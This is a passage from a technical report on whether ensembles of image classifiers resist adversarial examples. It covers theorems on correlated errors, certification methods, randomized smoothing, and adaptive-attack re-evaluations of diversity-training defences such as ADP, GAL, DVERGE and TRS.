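The committee is therefore wrong on about 0.09% of photographs, less than a hundredth of each member's error rate.

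This calculation applies to photographs that turn up by chance, not to an attacker who searches around one photograph for an error the models share. Protection against that attacker depends on the photograph's distance from the nearest shared error, which an error rate of 0.09% doesn't determine.

### Nine flat boundaries

A committee of linear models illustrates how much the distance can grow. The example is original to this report.

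Suppose *k* two-class linear models all label an image correctly, and each model's boundary is at distance *d* from the image. Let **w**ᵢ be the vector of length 1 that points from the image toward the nearest point on model *i*'s boundary, and suppose these *k* vectors are at right angles to one another. A change **δ** to the image fools model *i* once **w**ᵢ·**δ** exceeds *d*.

The components of Gaussian noise along perpendicular directions are independent, so these models' errors on noisy copies of the image are too. With *d* = 0.23 and noise of σ = 0.1, the half-space formula gives each model an error rate of about 1%. A majority of nine such models is wrong on about one noisy copy in 60 million.

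The attacker adds the directions together:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = d\,(\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{w}_k), \qquad \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2 = d\sqrt{k}$$

This change reaches all *k* boundaries at once, and making it any longer fools every model. No shorter change reaches them all, because a change's squared length is at least the sum of its squared components along the *k* directions. For nine models the length is 0.69, an eighth of the typical length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image. If each model's score is its distance from its boundary, reversing the average score takes a change of the same length. Fooling only *m* of the models takes a change of length *d*√*m*.

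Perfect independence thus triples the distance an attacker must move the image. It reduces the error rate under noise far more. The average of the nine models errs on about three noisy copies in a trillion, while a single model errs on one in a hundred. As with a single flat boundary, an error can be close to the image even if noise almost never produces it.

If the directions are partly aligned, the gain shrinks. When every pair of vectors has cosine ρ, the cost of fooling all *k* models is

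$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

As *k* grows, this approaches *d*/√ρ and never exceeds it.

| What the attacker wants from nine models | Cost with ρ = 0 | Cost with ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A rejection under unanimity | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| A wrong majority (five models) | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| A wrong average or a wrong unanimous answer | 0.69 | 0.40 |

With ρ = 0.25, fooling even a million models would require moving the image less than 0.46, twice the distance needed to fool one. To see why there is a limit, suppose that each model's direction has cosine *c* with one common direction and that the models otherwise have nothing in common. Then ρ = *c*², and *d*/√ρ equals *d*/*c*, which is how far the image must move along the common direction to fool every model, however many there are.

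The first row of the table doesn't improve as models are added. To force a rejection under unanimity, the attacker has to fool only one member, so the perturbation needed stays at size *d* however many models vote. If the members had unequal margins, its size would equal the smallest margin, and adding members could lower that size but never raise it.

A committee would need 58 perfectly orthogonal models with *d* = 0.23 to push the nearest unanimous error beyond 1.74, the longest change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. If ρ were above about 0.0175, no number of models would be enough. Some of the average cosines between the gradients of Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks were above that value and others were below it. Those networks aren't linear, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that nearly orthogonal directions can still be too similar for even a large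 committee to reach that distance.

Fooling directions that point away from each other would help more. If two models had exactly opposite directions, no change could fool both, but the image would lie in a strip between two parallel boundaries. The models would agree only inside that strip and never on "dog", so they could not both be accurate. Charles and colleagues proved that all linear classifiers that separate the same training data share at least one direction in which a long enough change fools them all.

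The gain also depends on the norm. Models that use different sets of pixels have orthogonal directions, but changes to different pixels don't add up in the L∞ norm. If such models have equal L∞ margins, a committee of any size is no harder to fool than one of its members.

### Bounds from gradients and smoothness

A theorem about neural networks has to allow for gradients that change from place to place. *TRS* (2021), which is named after the training method it introduces, does this with a smoothness condition. A network with loss ℓ is β-smooth if, for all inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and every label *y*,

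$$\|\nabla \ell(x_1,y) - \nabla \ell(x_2,y)\|_2 \leq \beta\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

A small β means the gradient turns slowly, so its direction at the original image is close to its direction anywhere the attacker can reach.

The paper's upper bound covers a source network *F* and a target network *G* whose gradients are never longer than *B*. Let ξ stand for a network's average loss on ordinary images, and let *S* be the largest cosine between the two networks' loss gradients at any input. Within an L2 budget of ε, the probability that an attack on *F* also fools *G* is at most

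$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network assigns to a wrong label on a real image. The bound holds only for budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive.

The expression in the large brackets comes from the fact that a change can point straight along one gradient but cannot be close to both if they differ. The expression equals 2 if the gradients can coincide and about 1.71 if they are always at right angles. With β close to zero, orthogonal gradients extend the range of budgets that the theorem covers by only 17%. Fooling two orthogonal models in the half-space committee takes a change 41% larger than fooling one, so the theorem captures less than half of that gain.

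For example, suppose both networks have an average loss of 0.1, ℓ_min is 3, *B* and ε are both 1, and β is negligible. The bound is then 20% for identical gradients and 15.5% for orthogonal ones.

Real networks rarely satisfy the condition on the budget. If a network is 99% confident in a wrong label on even one real image, its loss for that label is only about 0.01, so ℓ_min is at most about 0.01. With *B* = 1 and orthogonal gradients, the theorem then applies only to budgets below about 0.006.

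The role of β is more informative than the numbers. Two zigzag lines made of tiny 45-degree steps, one rising wherever the other falls, are at right angles at every point but follow almost the same path, so a change that crosses one soon crosses the other. Two jagged decision boundaries can do the same in image space. Low gradient similarity is therefore weak evidence of separate errors unless the networks are also smooth, which fits the frequent transfer of adversarial examples between Liu and colleagues' networks.

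*TRS* also contains a lower bound, meant to show when transfer is unavoidable. For an attack that always fools the source, it puts the transfer probability at no less than

$$1 - \eta_F - \eta_G - \frac{\varepsilon + c_F + \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S'}}{\varepsilon + c_G}$$

where η is a network's error rate on ordinary images and *S*′ is the smallest cosine between the two gradients at any input. The constants *c* come from dividing a change in loss by the length of the gradient. For the source, *c*_F is the largest such ratio over all images, with an allowance for curvature added. For the target, *c*_G is the smallest, with the allowance subtracted.

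The theorem's lower bound on the transfer probability rises as the gradients become more similar, but it is uninformative even for two identical copies of a network, which share every adversarial example. Their gradients coincide, so the square root is zero. The largest ratio can't be below the smallest, so the fraction is at least 1, and the lower bound is therefore zero or less.

Another theorem in the same paper does not involve gradients. Suppose two binary classifiers each have an error rate of at most *e* on ordinary inputs, and an attack changes the probability of any set of inputs by at most τ, so that attacked inputs are statistically similar to ordinary ones. If the attack fails on the first classifier with probability at most *a*, it fails on the second with probability at most *a* + 2*e* + τ. The paper presents this as an explanation for why attacks transfer, since accurate classifiers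 must have similar boundaries where data are common.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the theorem is informative only for attacks that change what the image really shows, which excludes adversarial examples in the usual sense. The first classifier misclassifies at most a fraction *e* of ordinary inputs. If an attack leaves the correct labels unchanged and shifts the distribution of inputs by at most τ, the classifier misclassifies at most a fraction *e* + τ of attacked inputs. To succeed nearly always, such an attack needs a τ near 1, and the guarantee for the second classifier again drops to zero or below.

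### Theorems that assume independent failures

In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether the diversity of models in a Rashomon set offers protection against adversarial examples. A Rashomon set contains all the models of some type that are nearly as accurate as the best one, and these models can use different evidence.

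One of their theorems is the random-error calculation applied to attacked inputs. Take any rule that alters each input, and suppose that it fools each of *k* models with probability at most *p*, where *p* is below one half. If the models' failures are independent, it fools the majority with probability at most

$$\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

For nine models and *p* = 0.1, this bound is 1.0%, which is looser than the exact 0.09% but also falls exponentially with the size of the committee.

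The theorem allows any rule for altering inputs, including one designed against the whole committee, but its assumptions exclude the rules that work. In the half-space committee, a change slightly longer than 0.69 is certain to fool all nine models, so *p* is 1 instead of 1%. Only the attack has changed, which shows that independence depends on the attack as well as the models, and nobody can establish it by studying the models alone.

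A second theorem allows a correlation of up to *r* between any two models' failures. The bound becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(k-1)r]}{p(1-p)\,[1+(k-1)r] + k\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)^2}$$

With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.25, this bound is 15.8% for nine models and levels off at 12.3% for very large committees. It therefore never guarantees that the committee does better than one member, whose error rate is 10%. The correlation *r* would have to be below about 0.2 for the bound to guarantee that.

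The true failure rate can be much lower than this bound. Suppose that on a quarter of inputs all nine models are right or wrong together, and are wrong 10% of the time, while on the rest they fail independently at the same rate. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25, and the majority fails on 2.6% of inputs, almost 30 times the rate for fully independent models. Nearly all of these failures come from the inputs where the models fail together, and adding more models would not remove those.

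Hsu and colleagues put more weight on a defence they call reactive robustness, in which an organisation notices an attack on its deployed model and switches to another member of the Rashomon set. For linear models, they derive the same dependence on the angle between two models as Demontis and colleagues, so the attack does not harm an orthogonal replacement. For classifiers in general, they point out that the replacement's accuracy on the attacked inputs can exceed the original model's by at most the share of those inputs on which the two models disagree. If the two models disagree on 5% of those inputs, switching improves accuracy on them by at most five percentage points.

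They tested this on six datasets, including credit and criminal-justice records, with sets of roughly 100,000 to 1.5 million small decision trees. They attacked the best tree in each set and measured how well the others classified the altered records. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary records usually classified the altered ones more accurately, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. On the other two, some trees that agreed completely with the best tree on ordinary records still resisted the attack, so disagreement on ordinary records imperfectly predicts disagreement under attack.

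In these tests, the attacker targeted one tree and the defender acted after the attack. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target several models at once, which could in theory cancel the benefit. They argue that such attacks take a lot of computation and may not always exist, and they report that switching remained feasible for decision trees even when the attacker targeted several. For linear models, however, these attacks take little computation, because the attacker only has to add the models' directions together.

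### A theorem about pairs of similar images

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) proves that a committee of two networks has a lower expected error than a single network on certain difficult images. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, and the committee either averages their scores or takes the higher score for each class.

The difficult images come in ambiguous pairs, which are two very similar images with different correct labels. Adversarial training makes a network's scores change slowly as the image changes. If the network gives the first image a high score for "cat", it must also give the second a score of at least 0.5 for "cat", and so gets the second one wrong. The proof assumes that the scores in these forced mistakes are only slightly above 0.5.

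Two networks that fail on different images can do better together than either does alone. If each is confidently right about an image that the other narrowly misclassifies, the confident answer outweighs the mistake in both cases, and the committee gets both images right.

Let *p* be the probability that a network classifies an image correctly, as the paper defines it, and let *q* = *p* − *p*²/2 be the probability that it gets a particular image of the pair right and the other wrong. The paper's formulas for the expected error on a pair then simplify to

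$$\text{one network: } 1 - q \qquad\qquad \text{two networks: } 1 - 3q^2$$

The second formula follows from counting cases. The networks succeed on different images with probability 2*q*², in which case the committee makes no error, and on the same image with probability 2*q*², in which case the committee gets one of the two wrong. In all other cases the formula counts both images as errors. The committee is better when *q* exceeds one third, which requires *p* to be above 42.3%. The paper states 42.5%.

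At *p* = 0.5, the expected error falls from 62.5% to 57.8%. In the ideal case of *p* = 1, it falls from 50% to 25%, because the networks choose different images half of the time. These figures depend on multiplying *q* × *q*, which assumes that the networks' choices are independent, and the error would not fall at all if both networks always chose the same image.

This assumption is again about fixed inputs. The theorem averages over networks and over pairs of existing images, and doesn't include an attacker who searches for a point that both networks get wrong. It explains how a committee can recover some of the accuracy that smooth networks lose between neighbouring classes. Although the paper's title refers to adversarial defence, the theorem doesn't bound the committee's error under a worst-case perturbation.

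### Certifying a whole committee

Jonas and Evans prove, one image at a time, that the models have no joint vulnerability, so they don't need to assume independence. Each proof covers every allowed change to the image, including any that no attack has found.

The simplest method checks the members separately. If at least one member is provably right about every allowed version of an image, the members can never all agree on a wrong answer, so the unanimity rule is safe. If more than half are provably right, the majority rule is safe too. But these checks miss many safe committees. Every member might have an adversarial example at a different place within the budget, and the committee would still be safe under unanimity.

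Jonas and Evans capture some of these cases by certifying the average of the members' scores, which they can treat as one large network. They prove that if averaging is robust on an image, so is unanimity, because if every member scores a wrong label above the correct one, that label's average score is also higher.

The member that prevents a unanimous error can be a different one for each altered image, so a committee can be certified even if every member is vulnerable on its own. Jonas and Evans's proof refers to one member or another being robust, which is more than the theorem needs. Ruling out a unanimous error does not guarantee that the committee's averaged prediction is correct, since one extreme score can decide the average.

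Their first certifier, MIPVerify, solves the problem exactly but was too slow for larger networks, so they used it on two shallow MNIST networks that were only 23% and 28% accurate under changes of 0.02 per pixel. For 100 test digits, they looked for the smallest change that would fool each network or the average of the two, measuring size by the sum of the changes to all pixels. The average had more certified digits than either network at every distance they plotted.

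The second certifier, the convex adversarial polytope, computes a larger but simpler region that contains every output a network could produce within the budget. If that region contains no wrong answer, the network cannot produce one within the budget. This certifier is faster, but it fails to certify some images that are safe.

Jonas and Evans applied it to committees of specialists. They trained each member to resist attacks on certain digits only. In the committee of ten, they trained one model to resist attacks on 0s, another on 1s, and so on. All members have the same small convolutional architecture, and attacks can change each pixel by at most 0.1.

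| Committee | Rule | Certified robust | Wrong on ordinary digits | Ordinary digits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general model | none | 72.7% | 5.0% | none |
| Two specialists | Averaging | 78.1% | 3.0% | none |
| Two specialists | Unanimity | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Five specialists | Averaging | 85.3% | 1.7% | none |
| Five specialists | Unanimity | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten specialists | Averaging | 85.6% | 1.5% | none |
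| Ten specialists | Unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

These guarantees hold against an attacker who knows everything about the committee. They improve by almost 13 percentage points as the committee grows from one model to ten, with nearly all of the improvement coming by the fifth model.

The improvement seems to come from specialisation rather than independent errors. The model that protects only 3s is certified on 84.2% of them, close to the figure for the whole committee of ten. Under unanimity, one protected member is enough to block an attack, so the committee does largely as well on each digit as the specialist for that digit. Certifying the average adds only 0.2 to 1.2 points to the unanimity figures, which probably come from checking members separately. The committee of ten also has ten times as many weights as the general model, and Jonas and Evans did not compare it with a single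 model of that size.

Specialisation also explains why the majority rule did so badly. With five models, the separate checks certified almost no digits, because the rule needs three models and only one of the five was trained to protect any given digit.

Committees whose members specialised in resisting particular wrong labels did poorly too. A pair that divided the wrong labels into even and odd was certified on only 35.6% of digits. Jonas and Evans attribute this to a test that favours protection by original digit. If the committee must be unanimous, a different check might help, which would only need to show that for each wrong label, some member never gives that label. One of their models is certified against being pushed to "7" on 98.4% of digits. If the other nine did as well for their own labels, at least 84% of digits would pass this check.

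The rejection column covers only ordinary digits. In the committee of ten, an attacker can cause a rejection through any of the nine members not trained to protect that digit. The model for 3s is certified on only 8.5% of all digits. Forcing a rejection is therefore probably easy for most images, although Jonas and Evans did not measure this.

They say their methods are limited to "tiny models", and they experimented only on MNIST. They also excluded committees that add random noise to the input, because the guarantees for these are only probabilistic. Later work on large networks has relied mainly on such noise.

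### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let *p*_A be the probability of that answer under the noise and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

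*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) emphasises that the method works with any model, because it uses only the base classifier's answers. The base classifier can therefore be a committee. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020) was an early example, and *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) proves that the same radius formula holds for a weighted average of several models.

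With two classes and an error rate of μ under noise, the formula becomes −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the distance to a flat boundary. Among all base classifiers with that error rate, an attacker needs the smallest shift to change the noisy answers of one with a flat boundary, so the formula gives a guaranteed distance for every smoothed classifier.

This gives the random-error calculation a legitimate use against attackers, because the defender adds the noise and the attacker can't choose it. If the members' errors under this noise are independent, a committee has a lower error rate and so a larger certified radius. For the average of the nine linear models, an error rate of three in a trillion gives a radius of 0.69, exactly the distance an attacker must move the input to fool the average. Even with the models' independence fully counted, this radius is only three times that of one model.

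However, nobody could observe an error rate that low. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.007%. The certified radius is then 3.8σ, or 0.38 in this example. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) tested smoothed committees on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Averaging several networks makes the scores vary less from one noisy copy of an image to the next, so more copies receive the same label. If that share rises from 90% to 95% in a two-class problem with σ = 0.25, the certified radius grows from 0.32 to 0.41. The benefit is greatest for images close to the decision boundary.

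Committees of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than their best member's, reaching 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. Ten fully independent linear models would more than triple the radius of one. The networks' much smaller gain suggests that their errors under noise overlap a lot, although the gain would look larger if the committees were compared with a typical member instead of the best one.

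Horváth and colleagues' certificates work for far larger networks than those of Jonas and Evans, but the guaranteed distances are small. An L2 radius covers every L∞ change up to that radius divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of colour values in the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.86 on CIFAR-10 guarantees safety against changes of about 4/255 per pixel, half the usual budget. On ImageNet images with 150,528 colour values, a radius of 1.11 guarantees less than 1/255. A committee of ten also needs ten times as much computation as a single network for every noisy copy.

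### Certificates that rest on the members

Other certificates for committees do not use differences between the members. *Boosting Certified $\ell_\infty$ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (2021) uses networks built so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. A weighted average of such networks, with weights that add up to one, has the same property. If a two-class network has a score of 0.1 for the correct class and the boundary is at zero, no change below 0.1 per pixel can fool it. The paper also gives a bound on the error on new images under attack. One term in the bound depends on the size of the base networks and does not grow as members are added, so a committee with lower error under attack in training gets a better guarantee.

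For a particular image, however, the committee's certified distance is the weighted average of its members' distances, so it never exceeds the largest of them. The certificate covers the case where one change is the worst for every member at once.

*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) combines one accurate but fragile network with one robust network. If the robust network's probabilities have weight α in the mixture, the fragile network can shift the result by at most 1 − α. The mixture is therefore safe wherever the robust network's probability for the correct class leads every other by at least

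$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

throughout the allowed region. With α = 0.8 the required lead is 0.25. The fragile network may be wrong on every altered image, and the guarantee still holds. But all of the protection comes from the robust network, and the mixture needs a clear lead where that network alone would need only a bare one.

A committee's certificate can also be false even when its members' certificates are correct. A cascading committee tries its members in order and returns the first answer that a member can certify. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that this procedure is unsound, meaning the committee may certify its answer for an image and still change that answer within the certified distance. Suppose the first model certifies an image as a cat. For an altered image within the certified distance, it still answers "cat" but can no longer certify the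 answer, because the altered image is closer to its decision boundary. The cascade then passes the altered image to the second model, which certifies it as a dog, so the committee's answer changes.

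## Tests of ensembles trained to differ

Separately trained networks share many errors, so several research groups have trained the members of an ensemble together to differ in their wrong answers, gradients, non-robust features or internal layers. Most of the tests use CIFAR-10 and ensembles that average the outputs of a few small networks, often three ResNet-20s. These ensembles usually resist adversarial examples made on other networks much better than they resist direct attacks.

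### Different wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). ADP makes members differ in how they spread probability over the wrong classes, because members that disagreed about the correct class would lose accuracy. If one member's second choice for a cat is "dog", another's might be "frog". This is meant to keep a change that pushes the first member to "dog" from doing the same to the second.

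For an ensemble of *K* members, take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scale them to a vector of length 1, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix *M*. Training minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k \;-\; \alpha\,H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta \log\det(M^{\top}M)$$

where *L*ₖ is member *k*'s ordinary loss and *H* is the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the ensemble is unsure. The determinant is 1 if the vectors are all at right angles and 0 if two of them coincide. Pang and colleagues proved that the determinant has no effect without the entropy term, because each member would simply give the correct class all the probability and leave nothing to spread. With three members and ten classes, the ideal solution gives each member three wrong classes of its own.

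ADP slightly improved accuracy on clean images. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01 per pixel, less than a third of the usual 8/255, it raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4%. The entropy term alone raised it to 43.2%, so about four fifths of the improvement came without the term that rewards diversity.

The 48.4% figure depended on a weak attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. They noticed that ADP appeared to beat an adversarially trained model, which was unlikely, and that PGD did worse against ADP than a similar attack without a random start. Pang and colleagues had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value that the random start placed at its lower limit could get no further than its original value. Tramèr and colleagues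 attacked the released networks with the same budget of 0.01 and strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Further attempts with the Brendel–Bethge attack | 0% |

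Unlike PGD, the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. It found errors that PGD had missed, but most of the drop in accuracy came from running PGD properly.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested ADP against an attacker who lacks the networks' weights. The attacker sends training images to the defended model, records its outputs, trains a surrogate network to imitate it, and makes adversarial examples on the surrogate. On CIFAR-10 the ADP ensemble did slightly worse than a single undefended network, and on Fashion-MNIST it did about the same.

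This is probably because ADP shapes predictions only at the training images. Two members can rank the incorrect classes differently at those images and still have decision boundaries in nearly the same place a short distance away.

### Different tasks

A 2019 defence by Verma and Swami uses an error-correcting code to give each ensemble member a different task. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one digit of it. For example, one member might learn to separate cats, ships and trucks from all other classes. The ensemble returns the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs, so it can tolerate a few wrong digits, just as a radio receiver can tolerate a few corrupted bits.

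Verma and Swami reported that their ensemble was 57% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attack with a budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to under 5%. They became suspicious because the ensemble was still nearly 40% accurate with a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can be that accurate on identical images from ten classes, so the attack must have been failing. A numerically unstable series of logarithms in the ensemble's output had spoiled the gradients. Removing the logarithms brought accuracy below 20%, and targeting each wrong class in turn from five random starts produced the rest of the drop.

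The code can correct only a limited number of wrong digits, and it doesn't prevent an attacker from searching for a change that flips more than that at once. Against Mahmood and colleagues' attacker, the coded ensemble did worse than an undefended network on CIFAR-10 unless the attacker had only 1% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST it did 6.82 percentage points better on average.

In 2023, Philippon and Gagné revisited these codes in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They compared fully independent members with members that share layers, and reported that coded ensembles can resist adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles. Sharing layers saves computation, but a perturbation that disrupts a shared layer affects every member that uses it.

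### Different gradients, and Ensemble Adversarial Training

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tried to make the members' loss gradients point in different directions. If **g**ₐ and **g**ᵦ are the gradients of two members at an image, their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\mathbf{g}_a, \mathbf{g}_b)\big)$$

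where the sum runs over all pairs of members. This is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two gradients, and training adds it to the ordinary loss.

Kariyappa and Qureshi considered only black-box attackers. Their attacker trained a surrogate ensemble of five networks, using the same architecture and training data as the five-member target. The table gives the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its members are ResNet-20 networks and the perturbation budget is 0.03.

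| Training of the target | Clean images | Repeated gradient-sign steps | The same, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 67.7% | 50.0% |
| Ensemble Adversarial Training | 87.9% | 79.6% | 66.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 79.7% | 74.1% |

Ensemble Adversarial Training trains a model on adversarial examples made on several other models, which were trained beforehand and stay fixed, so that the new model learns to resist examples that transfer. Despite the method's name, the result can be a single model. In this test, the method resisted both attacks better than GAL, which separates the models' gradients, and lost less accuracy on clean images. Combining the two methods worked best against the stronger attack.

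With a budget of 0.09, the attack with momentum reduced the accuracy of the GAL ensemble to 11.7% and that of the one with Ensemble Adversarial Training to 30.5%. A direct attack did as much damage to GAL with a much smaller budget. *TRS* reports that 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.01 reduced the accuracy of a GAL ensemble trained for that paper to 8.3%.

### Different non-robust features

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, used the idea that shared non-robust features cause transfer. Their method starts with two training images, *x* and *x*ₛ, and changes *x*ₛ slightly until one layer of member *j* responds to it much as it responds to *x*:

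$$x'_j = \arg\min_{z} \|h_j(z) - h_j(x)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

where *h*ⱼ is the activity of that layer. If *x* shows a frog and *x*ₛ a ship, the result still looks like a ship to a person, but member *j* tends to see a frog. All the other members then learn to label the image "ship". Member *i* minimises

$$\sum_{j \neq i} L(f_i,\, x'_j,\, y_s)$$

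where *y*ₛ is the correct label of *x*ₛ.

If member *i* relied on the same faint frog pattern as member *j*, it would misclassify these images, so training pushes it to use other evidence, while member *j* can keep its pattern. In ordinary adversarial training, each network is trained on attacks against itself and loses its own non-robust features, which lowers accuracy on clean images. DVERGE lets each member keep some of these features as long as the others don't use them. Unlike in Ensemble Adversarial Training, the networks that supply the examples also continue to be trained. The members are updated in turn, and all of them diverge from one another.

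Yang and colleagues report that DVERGE nearly eliminates transfer between members and makes the ensemble much more robust to examples made on outside networks. They designed it to resist such examples, and recommend adding adversarial training against attackers with full access to the ensemble. *TRS* reports that a DVERGE ensemble was 37.1% accurate under a direct attack with a budget of 0.01 and 10.5% accurate with a budget of 0.02. DVERGE did far better than ADP or GAL, but even the larger budget is only about 5/255.

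### Why direct attacks succeed where transferred ones fail

With DVERGE, an adversarial example made on one member rarely fools another, which is close to the ideal that the other methods aim for. The ensemble can still be easy to fool if an attacker has access to all the members and follows the gradient of their average output. That gradient combines the changes that work on each member.

If three members of an ensemble have flat decision boundaries that are at right angles to each other and equally far from an input, a change just large enough to fool one member never fools another. But the smallest change that fools all three is only √3, or about 1.73, times as long in L2. A transfer rate of zero between members therefore doesn't rule out an error that all of them share at less than twice the distance.

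Examples from outside networks are also a weaker test because they rely on patterns that ordinarily trained networks tend to use. Diversity training can move the members' boundaries away from the directions these examples follow, leaving the ensemble with other weaknesses that are hard to find using a surrogate with ordinary training. An attacker is more likely to find them by imitating the defended model, as in Mahmood and colleagues' experiment, or by training the surrogates with the same diversity method. The surrogates in the *TRS* transfer tests, however, had only ordinary training.

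A failed direct attack can be misleading too, as the first evaluation of ADP was. When a defence changes the shape of the loss, a ten-step attack may no longer find an error that is still nearby. An ensemble can therefore have good accuracy under both transfer attacks and short direct attacks even if its members share many errors.

### Different gradients and smoother networks

*TRS* penalises both similar gradients and large ones. Keeping gradients small tends to make networks smoother, which its theorems require. For members *F* and *G*, the added loss is

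$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(\mathbf{g}_F, \mathbf{g}_G)| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \leq \delta} \Big(\|\mathbf{g}_F(\hat x)\|_2 + \|\mathbf{g}_G(\hat x)\|_2\Big)$$

The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. With two members, GAL is instead lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions, so any small change that makes one member more certain of the correct class makes the other less certain. The second term shrinks the gradients at the point near each training image where they are largest.

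The paper compares the methods on CIFAR-10 under the same direct attacks.

| Method | FGSM, budget 0.02 | PGD with 50 steps, budget 0.01 | PGD with 50 steps, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, gradient similarity term only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, both terms | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The most informative result is in the fourth row, where making the gradients differ, without making them smaller, produced an ensemble that looked fairly robust to a single step but had no resistance to 50 smaller ones. The penalty changes the gradient at the original image, which is all that the single-step attack, FGSM, relies on, but the decision boundaries apparently stayed close to the image.

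When TRS reduced the gradients only at the training images, and not around them, it scored 15.7% at a budget of 0.01 instead of 50.5%. Much of its advantage therefore comes from searching the neighbourhood of each image.

TRS also did best against adversarial examples made on outside ensembles when the changes were large. The attacker had 18 attempts per image and succeeded if any worked. With a budget of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, about 15/255, TRS was over 25% accurate and every other method was below 6%. With very small budgets, DVERGE did about as well as TRS.

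These results are weaker evidence for diversity than they seem, because the smoothness term would also make a single network harder to fool. If a network's gradient is small everywhere near an image, its loss can rise only slowly in any direction. In the paper's comparison of the two terms, smoothness contributed slightly more. To find out how much the members' differences contribute, one would also have to train a single network with the smoothness term and the same total computation.

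### Different layers

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), studied networks made smoother by limiting their Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Lowering this constant made individual networks more robust but also made adversarial examples transfer more often between them, which is a drawback in an ensemble. This fits Wu and colleagues' results with averaged gradients, and it doesn't contradict the theory behind TRS, which requires dissimilar gradients as well as smoothness.

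*LOTOS* (2024), short for layer-wise orthogonalization for training robust ensembles, is designed to counter this effect inside the networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and so amplifies some directions more than others. Let *A* and *B* be the matrices of corresponding layers in two members, and let **v** be a direction that *B* amplifies strongly. LOTOS trains the first member to keep *A***v** short, and trains the second to do the same for directions that *A* amplifies strongly. A pattern that strongly affects one member's layer should then have little effect on the other's.

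The method reduces transfer between members but makes each member slightly less robust, and its tests mostly use black-box attacks. Orthogonality between the directions that members amplify has the clearest meaning in the first layer, where all members receive the same pixels. Deeper in the network, reordering one member's internal units changes the directions its next layer amplifies without changing any of its answers, so orthogonality in those layers might do less to keep members from making the same errors.

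### Adding adversarial training

None of these methods makes an ensemble robust at the usual budget without adversarial training, so later studies combine the two. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, compared seven such combinations, including their own collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT). All used three ResNet-20 networks and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

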